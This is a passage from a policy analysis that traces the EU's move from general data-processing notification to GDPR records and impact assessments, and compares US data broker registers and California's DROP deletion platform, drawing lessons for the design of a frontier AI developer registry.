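The Working Party concluded that enforcement was by far the most common use of the register, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. It counts as enforcement even when an official only looks up a company's address before an inspection. A filing helps find a problem only when something in it leads an official to inspect the company, and the authorities did not report how many inspections began that way or how many breaches they found through a filing. The only such figures in this history are CNIL's for 2012, and they give no share to inspections prompted by a declaration.

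Many authorities also had to ask organisations for more information after reading the form. This suggests a weakness in the form, although it might equally mean that the filing led officials to ask a good question.

Eight member states charged for notification, with fees from €23.29 to €598.86. Some varied the fee by staff numbers and turnover, or by whether the controller filed on paper or online, and two charged again for amendments. In six of the eight states the authority kept the money, and in the other two it went to the government. The six authorities that kept the fees earned between €9,855 and €15,795,000 a year from them, which made up between 1.2 per cent and 100 per cent of their budgets.

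An authority funded entirely by these fees had a strong reason to value the forms regardless of their content, while one that received nothing had a reason to want to stop receiving them, because it had to process them out of its general budget. The Working Party did not publish the answers by country alongside the fees, so the paper does not show whether the six authorities that kept fee income were also the six that found everything useful. It also reported that 17 authorities charged for prior checking, but did not explain how that fits with only eight states charging for notification and only 15 authorities linking the two.

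The paper's conclusions still contain two drafting notes to add information from members' replies, another sign of haste. The answers still have some value, since the people who handled the filings every day were well placed to judge them. But they are regulators' opinions of their own tool, and they do not show whether registration made anyone's data safer.

### Notifying only risky processing

The 2011 paper is stronger on why the forms disappointed. The Working Party described the answers as vague statements about broad categories, whereas regulators needed details of particular uses of data that put people at risk. The forms also had little to do with how companies operated. A firm that took data protection seriously already wrote policies and reviewed its systems, often several times as the technology changed. To notify, it had to write separate answers in the authority's format, and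 firms in several countries had to do this repeatedly, in different languages. After filing, firms often forgot about the form until something significant changed or the renewal came due.

Like CNIL in 1980, the Article 29 Working Party thought that companies benefited from having to fill in the form. But it now wanted every organisation to keep an inventory of its processing and to prove on request that it followed the law, whether or not it had to file. It also no longer saw the register as a good way to inform individuals, who it thought were better off getting information from the organisation itself.

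The authorities wanted to replace the general duty to notify with a duty limited to a list of risky kinds of processing. The Garante suggested most of the entries. The list would depend on the purpose of the processing as well as the type of data, so it would cover genetic data used for decisions that could harm a person, but not a test that a customer ordered of her own DNA.

Those who had to notify would send documents they already had, such as internal policies, the results of privacy impact assessments (studies of a project's risks to people's privacy) and the binding rules that multinationals adopt for moving data between their own companies. Small businesses could send something much simpler, such as a decision that no staff member may take personal data out of the office on a portable device. For a frontier AI developer, the equivalent documents would be its safety policy and test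 results.

This is a sensible answer to the problem of vague forms, because a company writes an internal test report for people who have to act on it. But internal documents can also be vague or self-serving, and a company that knows its reports will go to a regulator may write them differently. The authorities did not discuss that risk, though they worried that organisations no longer required to notify might think they could relax, and that exempting every company with a data protection official would leave regulators with an incomplete view of their country.

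The authorities proposed looser obligations for themselves. Each would decide what to do with the filings, whether to ask for more information, carry out a prior check, plan audits "or even to do nothing with the information". They wanted this flexibility because they differed greatly in size and budget. But if nobody has to read them, filings can pile up under a narrow duty to file as they did under a broad one. The narrower duty would produce fewer filings, each more worth reading, but the proposal did nothing else to ensure that anyone read them.

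The members also voted on three options, and the chairman reported the result, without vote counts, in a covering letter from the Article 29 Working Party (2011). A "vast majority" wanted organisations to notify only risky processing, rather than keep the existing duty or abolish notification completely. A very narrow majority would have let each country decide whether to keep a basic register of contact details and types of business. Supporters of such a register argued that an authority cannot supervise organisations it doesn't know about, while others replied that authorities could get the same details from existing company registers and databases.

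In six years the authorities had gone from defending the general duty to voting to end it, without any new measurement of what it achieved. The change was smaller than it seems, because exemptions had already removed most ordinary processing from the duty in several countries. The main difference would have been in how new kinds of processing were treated. Under a general duty with exemptions, a controller must file a new kind of processing until someone exempts it, whereas under a list it need not file until someone adds that kind of processing.

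For this reason the Working Party wanted to keep the list out of the main legislation, where it would be slow to amend, but it could not settle who should amend the list instead. National authorities could act quickly, but their lists would come to differ. The Working Party had no power to bind anyone, and it thought the existing committee procedure worked badly for questions of substance. Compute thresholds such as New York's raise the same problem, because someone has to amend them as training methods change.

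## Why the GDPR ended general notification and what replaced it

In May 2003 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, wanted to keep the general duty to notify, but in January 2012 it proposed abolishing the duty. In between, it gathered many opinions about notification and very few measurements of what notification achieved.

### From a simpler form to no form

The European Commission's *First report on the implementation of the Data Protection Directive (95/46/EC)* (2003) responded to governments and companies that wanted lighter notification rules. The Commission agreed that notification should be simpler, but thought governments could simplify it without a new law by making wider use of the Directive's exemptions. It also thought it was too early to rewrite a law that most member states had put into effect only in 2000 or 2001, and it suspected that many of the proposed changes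 would reduce protection as well as costs.

The same report contains better evidence against notification than the complaints about paperwork. The Directive's form asked controllers about planned transfers of data outside the EU, so the authorities should have been able to count them. In 2001 most authorities could not. France knew of 600 transfers, Spain of 1,352 and Denmark of 150, figures that the Commission considered insignificant. It suspected that many companies were sending data abroad without authorisation, and it saw little or no sign of enforcement. The register was failing at a simple task, either because controllers were leaving transfers off the form or because officials were not adding up the answers.

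The Commission did not blame the forms, though. It thought that authorities were underfunded and gave enforcement a low priority, that controllers complied patchily because they were unlikely to be caught, and that people knew little about their rights.

By November 2010 the Commission had partly accepted the critics' view. In its plan for reform, the European Commission (2010) reported a general consensus among controllers that the duty was cumbersome and did not in itself add any real protection for people's data. Controllers paid for the forms, so their view is unsurprising. But the Commission still intended to simplify the system, possibly with one registration form for the whole EU. In 2011 the national authorities told it that they wanted to be notified only of risky processing, and on 25 January 2012 it proposed a regulation without a general duty to notify.

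### How the Commission priced the forms

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2012), which accompanied the proposal, estimated that notification cost firms about €130 million a year. The authorities' annual reports for 2009 listed 552,840 new notifications, which Commission staff rounded up to 650,000 because Germany, Spain, Portugal, Hungary and Latvia had sent no statistics. They multiplied this by €200 per notification, assuming that each took a clerk four hours at €50 an hour.

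The rounding accounts for about €19 million of the total and is a guess. The €200 figure is based on information from two authorities. A Dutch company needed about half a day to notify, and a Luxembourg company had to complete three or four forms at around €100 each. The British form seemed consistent with that figure, and the staff assumed that most other countries were similar.

The Commission's survey of small and medium-sized firms is a rough check. Eighty-two firms gave a cost for notifying; 32 said less than €100 and 24 said more than €500. Even if every firm had paid the lowest amount its answer allowed, the average would be about €198, so the true average was probably above €200. However, firms may have included fees, legal advice or several forms in their answers.

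Fees and lawyers could cost far more than the clerk. The Commission gave the example of a chain of shops in 15 member states, ten of which required it to notify. Four hours of legal advice in each of the ten cost €10,000 in total and the authorities' fees came to €2,475, or about €1,250 per country altogether. Four-fifths of this went on finding out what each country's law required. The single EU form the Commission considered in 2010, with a single set of exemptions, would have saved much of that money without abolishing the duty to notify.

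Notification also made up only about 2.5 per cent of the €5.3 billion that the Commission estimated firms spent each year on the Directive's information duties. Differences between national laws accounted for €2.9 billion, and the Commission described notification as far from the most economically important of the duties.

The duty that replaced notification would cost firms more than four times as much. Under the reform, controllers would have to be able to show that they followed the law, which the Commission expected to take four hours of clerical work every three years. Across the roughly 8.8 million controllers it counted, that comes to around €580 million a year. The Commission's net saving of €1.56 billion a year adds up only if it deducted a cost of about that size. Almost all the gross savings came from replacing the national laws with a single one.

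Other parts of the reform were expensive too. A small impact assessment would cost a company €14,000, the same as 70 notifications. If one large company in ten had to hire a full-time data protection officer, the salaries would come to €320 million a year. According to Hunton Privacy Blog's *UK Concerned About Economic Impact of European Data Protection Reform Proposals* (2012), the British government expected impact assessments alone to cost the UK about £80 million a year, and its Ministry of Justice objected to the extra red tape.

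The Commission's internal reviewers had criticised an earlier draft and asked for more evidence of the problems, including inconsistent enforcement (European Commission, 2012). The staff then revised all their estimates of administrative costs, but even the revised figures do not show that abolishing the forms would save firms money overall. The better argument was that companies and officials would do more good by spending their time on risky processing.

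### What Recital 89 objects to

In Recital 89 of the GDPR, lawmakers explained that they ended general notification because it created administrative and financial burdens but "did not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data". Britain kept the recital after it left the EU, and the quotation comes from the version on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 89 UK GDPR* page. Recitals are paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose. Courts use them to interpret the law, but they create no duties.

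The recital leaves open the possibility that notification helped in many cases, and lawmakers did not say how many. People who cite it as an official finding that registration fails are reading too much into it.

In Recital 89, lawmakers objected to "indiscriminate general notification obligations" and wanted to replace them with procedures for processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Their examples include processing that uses new technologies, and new kinds of processing whose risks the controller has not yet assessed. Frontier training runs would fit both descriptions if the recital were about AI. A duty that covers a few dozen developers because of the unusual scale of their work is hardly indiscriminate, so Recital 89 gives critics of AI registries little support.

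Supporters of registries get little help from it either. Most authorities in 2011 wanted controllers to keep notifying them of risky processing, but under the GDPR a controller need not report even high-risk processing if it believes it has reduced the risk enough. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), whose recital already contained the phrase "in all cases", was closer to the authorities' wishes because it let each authority publish a list of processing on which controllers had to consult the authority. In the final law, the authorities' lists only determine who must write an impact assessment.

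### Records, assessments and consultation

The GDPR moved most of the paperwork from the authority's files to the company's.

| Under the 1995 Directive | Under the GDPR | When the authority sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Notification form | Internal record of processing (Article 30) | On request |
| Prior checking of risky processing | Impact assessment by the controller (Article 35) | On request, or during consultation |
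| Authority examines the processing before it starts | Consultation (Article 36) | If the controller finds that high risk remains |
| Public register | None | Not applicable |
| Optional in-house official | Data protection officer, compulsory for some | Receives the officer's contact details |

Article 30 requires nearly the same information as the Directive's form, plus, where possible, when the controller will delete the data. The organisation keeps the record itself, as with Sweden's lists of files after 1982. An inspector who asks for the record gets a current document from people who can explain it. But officials have no list that would show them companies they have never heard of.

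Article 35 applies to processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people. It names three cases: automated profiling that leads to decisions with serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. The controller has to describe the processing, justify it, assess the risks and explain how it will reduce them.

If the controller concludes that a high risk would remain, Article 36 requires it to consult the authority before it starts processing. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice. It can extend this period by six weeks and pause it while waiting for information. It can also forbid the processing. Member states may also require permission for some work in the public interest, such as public health.

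The controller thus decides whether the authority hears about the project. Commission staff noted a related weakness in 2012, writing that the scale and rigour of an assessment would depend on how the organisation perceived the risks. A careless company is likely to see few risks and so not consult the authority. The number of consultations therefore reflects how often companies doubted their own safeguards, and is a poor measure of how much risky processing goes on.

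Under the Directive, by contrast, each state decided which processing needed prior checking. The Commission received reports of about 15,000 prior checks for 2009, roughly one for every 37 new notifications. A frontier AI registry would have the same problem as Article 36 if developers had to file only when they judged their own models dangerous. A FLOP threshold is crude, but it does not depend on the developer's assessment of the risk.

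Public bodies must also appoint a data protection officer, as must firms whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. They send the officer's contact details to the authority, so a small filing requirement remains. The filing contains little more than New York's form for AI developers, and it gives inspectors a person to contact.

Finally, the GDPR strengthened the penalties. In 2012 the Commission listed Belgium, Denmark, Lithuania, Hungary, Austria, Poland and Sweden among the countries whose authorities could not fine controllers, and the Belgian authority could not order a controller to stop processing. Since 2018 authorities have been able to fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are half as high for breaches of the rules on records, assessments and consultation.

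### What the new duties have produced

An early test of Articles 35 and 36 came in autumn 2018, when a Swedish school tried out facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils. The Swedish data protection authority learned of the trial from press reports. In 2019 it fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor, partly because the school had not assessed the risks properly or consulted the authority beforehand. One case cannot show how often consultation fails, but here it failed because the people running the trial did not see it as high risk and so had no reason to tell the authority.

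The Commission's reviews of the GDPR mostly count what authorities did. The 2020 review reported that between 2016 and 2019 the authorities' combined staff grew by 42 per cent and their budgets by 49 per cent. According to the 2024 review, the authorities had opened more than 20,000 investigations on their own initiative and issued over 6,680 fines totalling about €4.2 billion.

This looks like a success for those who had argued that officials should stop processing forms and start inspecting, but the authorities also had more money, more staff and far larger fines, which would have increased enforcement even if the forms had stayed. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 01/2012 on the data protection reform proposals* (2012) had already doubted that lawmakers recognised how much the authorities' new duties would cost, and asked for an independent study. Governments did cover some of that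 cost, as budgets rose by about half.

### The retreat from record-keeping

The duty to keep internal records is now shrinking as well. Article 30 exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees unless their processing is more than occasional, involves sensitive data or is likely to put people at risk. Few small firms can rely on the exemption, because almost any employer processes payroll data every month.

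Lawmakers have argued about size thresholds since the first draft of the GDPR. In 2012 the Article 29 Working Party objected that people deserve the same protection whether a small firm or a large one handles their data, and recommended a threshold based on the nature and extent of the processing. This objection also applies to New York's AI law, which depends partly on the developer's size. A developer with modest revenue can train a dangerous model if investors pay for the compute.

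In May 2025 the Commission proposed that organisations with fewer than 750 employees should have to keep records only for high-risk processing, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation. A later compromise between negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament, set out in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026), raises the limit to 1,000 employees. Smaller organisations would keep records only of the activities likely to put people at high risk. The exemption would not cover public bodies, or companies that must appoint a data protection officer because their main business involves large-scale monitoring or sensitive data. Member states' ambassadors confirmed the text on 26 June 2026 and sent it to the Parliament, which still had to vote on it.

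The compromise goes part of the way towards the Working Party's position, because risky processing needs a record at a firm of any size, but it would still exempt most ordinary business. Companies with at least 250 employees made up only 0.2 per cent of EU companies in the Commission's 2012 figures, and those with 1,000 are rarer still. In a country without exemptions, a firm of 600 people that ran a customer loyalty scheme had to notify the authority under the Directive, and since 2018 it has had to keep a record instead. Under the compromise it would have to do neither unless the scheme was likely to put customers at high risk, so it might have no list of its processing to show an inspector.

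The same legislative package deals with a registration duty unrelated to data. Every importer and exporter of products containing fluorinated gases, which warm the climate, has to register with the EU. Europalov reports that about 2,000 new companies apply each month, many of them small car dealers who trade a few second-hand cars with the gas in their air conditioning. The rule was meant to monitor trade in these gases, but it also covers companies that barely trade in them. An AI registry could have the same problem if it covered every company that fine-tunes (trains a little further) somebody else's frontier model.

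A separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would change impact assessments. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025), a law firm's copy of the GDPR with the Commission's draft amendments of 19 November 2025 highlighted, shows that the Commission wants a common template and EU-wide lists of the processing that does and does not need an assessment, in place of the national lists. The common lists would remove one of the differences between countries that had made notification expensive for companies like the chain of shops. As with the old forms, companies may fill the template with standard phrases.

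The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). It will next negotiate with the Parliament and the Commission, White reported the following day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until those negotiations finish, Articles 35 and 36 remain as they are.

### Israel and Ukraine

Israel, which is outside the EU, narrowed its registration duty by itself. Its Privacy Protection Law of 1981 had required owners to register any database covering more than 10,000 people, as well as smaller ones that held sensitive data or belonged to public bodies. Amendment 13, in force since 14 August 2025, limits registration mainly to public bodies and to businesses that collect data on more than 10,000 people in order to pass it on to others. Other organisations need only notify the authority if they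 hold especially sensitive data on more than 100,000 people.

Israel therefore kept a register for the companies that people are least able to find. A customer knows her bank holds data about her and can ask the bank for it, but she probably doesn't know which firms trade in her address and shopping habits. This is a sensible reason to register data brokers but a weak one to register frontier developers, most of which are famous. It applies better to a lesser-known company that trains a very large model for internal use or for a government.

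Ukraine's law, in force from January 2011, required organisations to register each of their databases of personal data with a new state service. As fines for not registering approached, applications arrived faster than the service could handle them. In July 2013 parliament voted to end registration from the start of 2014 and gave supervision to its human rights commissioner. From then on, controllers had to notify the commissioner only of processing that posed a particular risk.

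Ukraine's lawmakers repeated a mistake that Sweden and Britain had made decades earlier. They chose a filing requirement that covered almost every organisation, then created an office too small to process the filings. Fines made the queue worse because people filed to avoid them. An AI registry with a clear threshold and a few dozen filers should not have this problem, but one with a vague definition might, because cautious companies would file just in case.

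### The missing comparison

The Commission had no baseline for judging whether people's data became safer or less safe when registration ended. In 2003 it admitted that it was hard to get accurate or complete information on whether controllers obeyed the law, and it relied on anecdotes and indirect signs such as the small number of complaints. In 2012 it wrote that notification imposed costs without "any clear corresponding benefit", citing businesses that found the forms bureaucratic and authorities that wanted to simplify them. These are informed opinions, not measurements of how well data was protected.

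Comparing the years before and after 2018 would not isolate the effect of ending general notification either, because the EU ended it on the same day that it introduced large fines, compulsory reporting of data breaches in every sector and stronger rights for individuals. The Israeli and Ukrainian reforms have a similar problem. Amendment 13 also gave the Israeli authority much stronger powers to fine, and Ukraine changed its regulator when it ended registration.

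Comparing EU countries with each other would be a better test. The Netherlands and Belgium had already exempted most processing before 2018, so the end of notification changed much less there than in countries with few exemptions. If registration had protected people, complaints or proven breaches of the rules should have risen more after 2018 in the countries with few exemptions, allowing for budgets and fines. The data would be poor, since authorities count complaints differently and a rise may only mean that more people know their rights.

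Without such a study, the end of general notification is weak evidence about any kind of registration. Politicians sometimes abolish useful duties, particularly when the businesses that pay for them complain. The case against broad registers rests on officials' reports of vague entries, missing filers and unread forms. A new AI registry could collect better evidence at little cost by logging, from its first day, which inquiries began with a filing and what each found.

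## How organisations that never register are found: data brokers in the United States

While Europe was giving up its general registers, four American states opened narrow ones for data brokers, companies that sell personal data about people they have no direct relationship with. Vermont passed its law in 2018, California in 2019, and Texas and Oregon in 2023. There are only a few hundred brokers, so an office could read every entry, but most consumers could not name one. Finding the brokers that never file is harder. In the 1980s, Britain's registrar had no independent list to check his register against, whereas each American regulator can at least consult the other three states' registers.

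### Four registers for one trade

The California Privacy Protection Agency, known as CalPrivacy, took over the state's register from the attorney general under the Delete Act of 2023. A firm has to register if it knowingly collects the personal data of consumers it has no direct relationship with and sells the data to third parties, according to CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (“DROP”) Update and Presentation* (2025). The other states have similar triggers with different exceptions. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, compared them in a letter to California officials, *Analysis Report of Data Broker Registration Gaps* (2025). The fees and penalties below for Vermont, Texas and Oregon are those that applied when each register opened.

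| | Vermont | California | Texas | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size exemption | None | Revenue under $25 million, data on fewer than 100,000 Californians and under half of revenue from selling data | Data on fewer than 50,000 Texans and under half of revenue from data | None |
| Credit reporting firms | Must file | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Yearly fee | $100 | $6,000 in 2026 | $300 | $600 |
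| Penalty for not filing | $50 a day, up to $10,000 a year | $200 a day | $100 a day, up to $10,000 a year | Up to $500 a day and $10,000 a year |
| Entries in April 2025 | 441, including expired ones | 459 | 226 | 275 |

California's fee is so much higher because it pays for a deletion platform as well as the register. White reports in *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike* that CalPrivacy's board has raised the fee to $9,500 for 2027.

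Vermont asks brokers whether people can opt out, whether the firm vets its buyers and how many security breaches it had in the past year. Texas asks for much the same, and Oregon asks mainly how people can opt out. California asks the most probing questions. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) lists them, and they cover precise location data, reproductive health data, children's data and the number of consumer requests. Since 2026 California has also required brokers to state whether they sell or share data with foreign actors, law enforcement or developers of generative AI.

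### Where the leads come from

Complaints are the cheapest source of leads, but they work badly here. Californians generally cannot sue a broker for breaking these laws, so they have to report it to CalPrivacy. To do that, they have to know that the broker exists, that it holds their data and that the agency exists. In a CalPrivacy survey that White describes, only 20 per cent of consumers had heard of the agency. Anyone can find websites that sell reports on named people by searching for their own name, so complaints are more likely to concern those sites than firms that sell mailing lists to other businesses.

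Market research suits this trade better, because a broker has to advertise to find customers. CalPrivacy (2026), which acted against both firms, reports that SalesIntel Research offered more than 200 million professional contacts and a product that identifies the people behind visits to a client's website, and that Background Alert promoted its ability to dig up "scary" amounts of information. The agency has carried out sweeps for unregistered brokers, and in November 2025 it set up a Data Broker Enforcement Strike Force, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Market research would miss a broker that sells only to a few regular clients, just as it would miss an AI developer that trains a model for its own use.

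Business partners could also check whether a company has registered, as the UK Health Security Agency does before it shares health data. American data buyers have less reason to check, because the Delete Act fines brokers, not their customers. But brokers deal with one another and must know of firms that have not registered. Haydn Sweterlitsch of Cuebiq, a broker with an unusually high number of opt-out requests, said in Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* that some came through upstream partners. An authority could ask every registered broker to name its suppliers and then check whether they have registered.

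Names complicate all of these methods, because an official who finds an unfamiliar one may have found either a broker that has not registered or a registered broker using another name. In December 2025 CalPrivacy warned that some brokers used trade names or websites that did not appear on their registration. Gueorguieva and colleagues also found apparently unrelated firms in different states with nearly identical privacy policies, and sometimes the same contact details.

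### Comparing the lists

Over five days in April 2025, Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and EFF copied the data broker registers of California, Vermont, Oregon and Texas, along with an older California register kept by the attorney general. They matched entries by business name, email address and web domain, and found 750 different brokers. Of these, 291 were missing from California's current register, 309 from Vermont's, 475 from Oregon's and 524 from Texas's (*Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?*, 2025).

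Each of these figures is 750 minus the number of firms on that state's register. The method treats any firm that had ever filed in one state as one that might have to file in the others. The two groups acknowledged that they had not proved any violation, since a firm may be exempt in one state, sell data only about residents of another, or have left the business.

The letter to California names all 291 firms and the registers on which each appeared, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others. About 100 had appeared only on California's own older register, which can't distinguish a firm that had closed from one that was avoiding registration. Another 150 or so had appeared on Vermont's register, which keeps expired entries back to 2019, but not on those of Texas or Oregon. Only 37 were on the Texas or Oregon registers, which date from 2024 and so are the most recent evidence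 that a firm was still a broker. Some of the 291 were probably late, because California's register had grown from 459 entries to 522 by the time the groups published their findings in June.

The list still contained good leads. It included SalesIntel, Cybba, S&P Global and a David Rickenbacher, apparently the man behind Rickenbacher Data, which trades as Datamasters. CalPrivacy later fined all four companies for missing the January 2025 deadline. Nothing published shows whether the agency used the letter. It did not need to, because all four had also been on California's older register, so officials could have found them by checking which firms had stopped filing. That is about the easiest search an authority can make, and a new AI registry could run it from its second round of filings.

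### Estimating how many firms are on neither list

Comparing two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many firms appear on neither. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose that one state's register has n1 firms, another's has n2, and m firms are on both. If registering in one state makes a firm no more or less likely to register in the other, the share of the second list that also appears on the first should be about the same as the share of all firms that appears on the first. In symbols, m / n2 = n1 / N, where N is the true number of firms. This rearranges to

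N = n1 × n2 / m.

In an invented example, the first list has 500 firms, the second has 250, and 200 are on both. Four-fifths of the firms on the second list are also on the first, so the first list should contain about four-fifths of all firms. The estimated total, N, is therefore 500 × 250 / 200 = 625. Together the lists contain 500 + 250 − 200 = 550 different firms, so about 75 are on neither.

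The estimate is too low if the same firms tend to register everywhere. Suppose the 625 firms are only the conscientious ones, and another 300 never register anywhere. Those 300 appear on neither list, so the formula still gives 625 when the true number is 925. This situation is more likely in practice, because a company with a good lawyer will probably file in every state that requires it, and a company that ignores one state's law will probably ignore the others.

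Different definitions usually push the estimate the other way. Of the 250 firms on the second list, 50 are not on the first. If the first state exempts all 50, they never had to register there. Without them the second list has 200 firms, all of which are on the first, and the formula gives 500 × 200 / 200 = 500. The estimated number of firms on neither list falls from 75 to zero, although no firm has changed its behaviour.

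The real registers have different filing rules and are hard to match by name, and both problems affect the estimate. About 170 of the 291 firms missing from California's register had an entry in Vermont, so the overlap between the two is about 271. The formula then gives 459 × 441 / 271, or about 747 firms. The two lists together contain 629, which suggests that 118 are on neither. But many of the Vermont firms are credit bureaus, which California exempts, or have expired entries. If 100 of the 170 did not have to file in California, the estimate falls to about 578 firms, with 49 on neither list. Altrata had registered under half a dozen names, and each missed match makes the overlap smaller and the estimate larger.

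The calculation is therefore better at showing that firms are missing than at counting them. It would work better if the second list did not depend on firms reporting themselves. Buyers' purchase records would be one such list, because even brokers that avoid every register have to invoice their customers.

### What it costs to be caught

Five fines from 2026 show how CalPrivacy punishes brokers that miss the deadline. Wyrick Robbins' *CalPrivacy’s Latest Data Broker Crackdown* and Rutan's *California Data Broker Developments* describe the first three, Captain Compliance's *CalPrivacy Hits Second Data Broker in Days* (2026) covers the fine against Cybba, and CalPrivacy announced the last.

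| Broker | Announced in 2026 | Fine | Fine divided by $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datamasters | 8 January | $45,000 | 225 days |
| S&P Global | 8 January | $62,600 | 313 days |
| LocateSmarter | 11 August | $116,490 | Includes other breaches |
| Cybba | 13 August | $52,400 | 262 days |
| SalesIntel | 1 September | $36,400 | 182 days |

Four of the five fines are exact multiples of the daily penalty, so they seem to have been calculated by counting the days each company was unregistered. PPC Land's *California data broker fined $45,000 for selling health condition lists* reports that Datamasters was unregistered from 1 February to 13 September 2025. That is 225 days, counting both the first and the last, which fits its fine. The penalty doesn't depend on the size of the company, so S&P Global, a worldwide financial data business, paid about as much per day as a small marketing firm.

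A broker that stays unregistered for a full year faces at most $73,000 in daily fines, while the 2025 registration fee was $6,600. On these two sums alone, a broker would expect to save money by not registering if it put its chance of being caught below about one in eleven. At the 2027 fee of $9,500, this break-even point rises to about one in eight. By September 2026 CalPrivacy had brought more than a dozen cases against unregistered brokers. That is about one in twenty of the 291 firms on the 2025 list, but one in three of the 37 strongest leads, so the real chance of being caught could be above or below the break-even point.

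Some of these cases uncovered problems beyond the failure to register. Datamasters had been selling lists of Californians with Alzheimer's disease and other conditions, and it had to stop. Orrick's *CalPrivacy fines data broker for alleged opt-out and registration violations* (2026) explains that LocateSmarter had demanded part of people's Social Security numbers before letting them opt out. These cases only weakly support the argument of Hadfield and colleagues that those who avoid a register deserve a closer look, because CalPrivacy chose which cases to pursue and may have picked brokers it was already worried about.

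Brokers that do register complain about paying for the system. Ben Isaacson, a privacy consultant, told the board in August that a single action against an unregistered broker could cover the platform's costs for 2027. The fines so far are far too small for that. The five in the table total about $313,000, while 580 registrations at $6,000 each bring in about $3.5 million.

### How registered brokers treat requests

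Brokers that register may still ignore the duties that come with registration. To find out how many do, van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues (2026), in *Let My Data Go*, tried in autumn 2025 to send a deletion request from a fictional man to each of the 535 brokers on California's register. They managed to send 322. Of the rest, 85 brokers wanted information the researchers couldn't or wouldn't make up, such as Social Security numbers, 45 gave no way to request deletion, and 25 were duplicate entries.

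Only 97 of the 322 (30 per cent) reported what they had done with the request, which the law requires within 45 days. Some of the others may have thought the confirmation page on their website was enough. The researchers also sent opt-out requests from an invented woman, and 22 per cent of brokers required her to verify her identity, which California forbids for opt-outs. Three brokers started sending marketing emails to the invented people, and one sent a sample of its records about real people. In *Consumer Beware!* (2025), an earlier test in which a researcher asked to see her own data, 195 of 454 registered brokers never responded.

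In tests like these, a broker may reasonably ignore a request from someone who doesn't exist, and the researchers couldn't check whether anyone's data had been deleted. Gueorguieva and colleagues avoided these problems by looking at the brokers' websites. After a deadline of 1 July 2025, only 9 per cent of 522 registered brokers had published all the required figures on the requests they received, and 45 per cent had published none. In a sample of 250 brokers, weighted to represent the whole register, 43 per cent did not let people use all of their privacy rights.

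California fines brokers for failing to register, but not for failing to publish these figures. That probably explains much of the difference in compliance, since the same companies had already registered and paid thousands of dollars. CalPrivacy also made checking harder by publishing zeros where brokers had left answers blank, so nobody could tell a firm that had received no requests from one that hadn't answered. Any registry can easily avoid this mistake by leaving unanswered fields blank.

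The best argument for the register is that nobody could have done this research without it. Gueorguieva and colleagues compare the register with a New York City law that requires independent audits of algorithms used in hiring. The city has no list of employers who use such tools, so if an employer has published no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law or has nothing to audit. Other researchers call this problem "null compliance".

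### One request to every registered broker

Contacting the 322 brokers took one student about 25 hours, and opting out took another student about 20. California has since replaced that work with a single form. The Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, or DROP, opened to residents in January 2026, and brokers had to begin processing requests on 1 August. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) outlines the procedure:

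1. A resident enters details such as her name, date of birth, postcode, email address and phone number.
2. The platform hashes them, meaning that it turns each one into a code from which the original is hard to recover. The same detail always produces the same code.
3. At least every 45 days, each broker downloads the list of codes, hashes its own records in the same way and looks for matches.
4. The broker deletes the matching records and reports the result of each request.

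Because the codes match only if the details are identical, brokers must first put their records into a standard format. Residents can improve their chances of a match by adding old addresses, phone numbers or their phone's advertising identifier. Legislators have since passed a law cutting the cycle to 30 days, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California’s Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow*.

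The platform makes gaps in the register matter much more, because a broker that never registers or signs in never receives the list of deletion requests. In the invented example, the first state's register had 500 of 625 brokers, so a deletion request would miss a fifth of them. The duty to delete applies to every broker, registered or not, which avoids the flaw in Britain's 1984 act. CalPrivacy can therefore order an unregistered broker to join, as it did with SalesIntel, but it has to find the broker first.

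The platform also gives brokers a new reason not to register, because a registered broker must now pay the fee and delete records that it could otherwise sell. The law counters this with a fine of $200 per request per day for failing to delete, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *DROP Is Now Live*. A broker with data on all 345,000 people who had signed up by mid-July could in theory owe about $2 billion after ignoring their requests for 30 days. So far the platform does not seem to have driven brokers away, since the register reached a record of more than 580 in June 2026, according to CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026). Publicity and fines may have brought in late filers faster than the duty to delete put others off.

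Slightly more firms use the platform than appear on the register. A company that starts selling data during the year has to open an account straight away but does not register until the following January, because registration covers the previous year's business.

By 7 August 2026, residents had submitted 450,000 requests and 30 per cent of registered brokers had started processing them. Brokers had 45 days to download their first list, so the low share does not show that the rest were refusing to comply. In October CalPrivacy announced that at least one broker had reported deleting data for 99.9 per cent of users, and that more than 150 had deleted data for a typical user. On 24 November it reported over 600,000 users with more than 200 deletions each on average, or at least 120 million deletions in total. That many would have been impractical if people had needed to write to each broker.

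Brokers report these figures themselves. According to Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a column for a company that sells a privacy app, a broker enters one of four codes for each request, meaning that it deleted a record, opted the person out of sale, held only exempt data or found nothing. A broker can correctly enter "deleted" after removing one phone number or a complete profile, and it may lawfully keep exempt data, data that it collected directly from the person and, for a time, backup copies. The code can also be wrong. In the 2025 test, 2.5 per cent of brokers answered the deletion request incorrectly, for example by telling the invented man that they had deleted his data.

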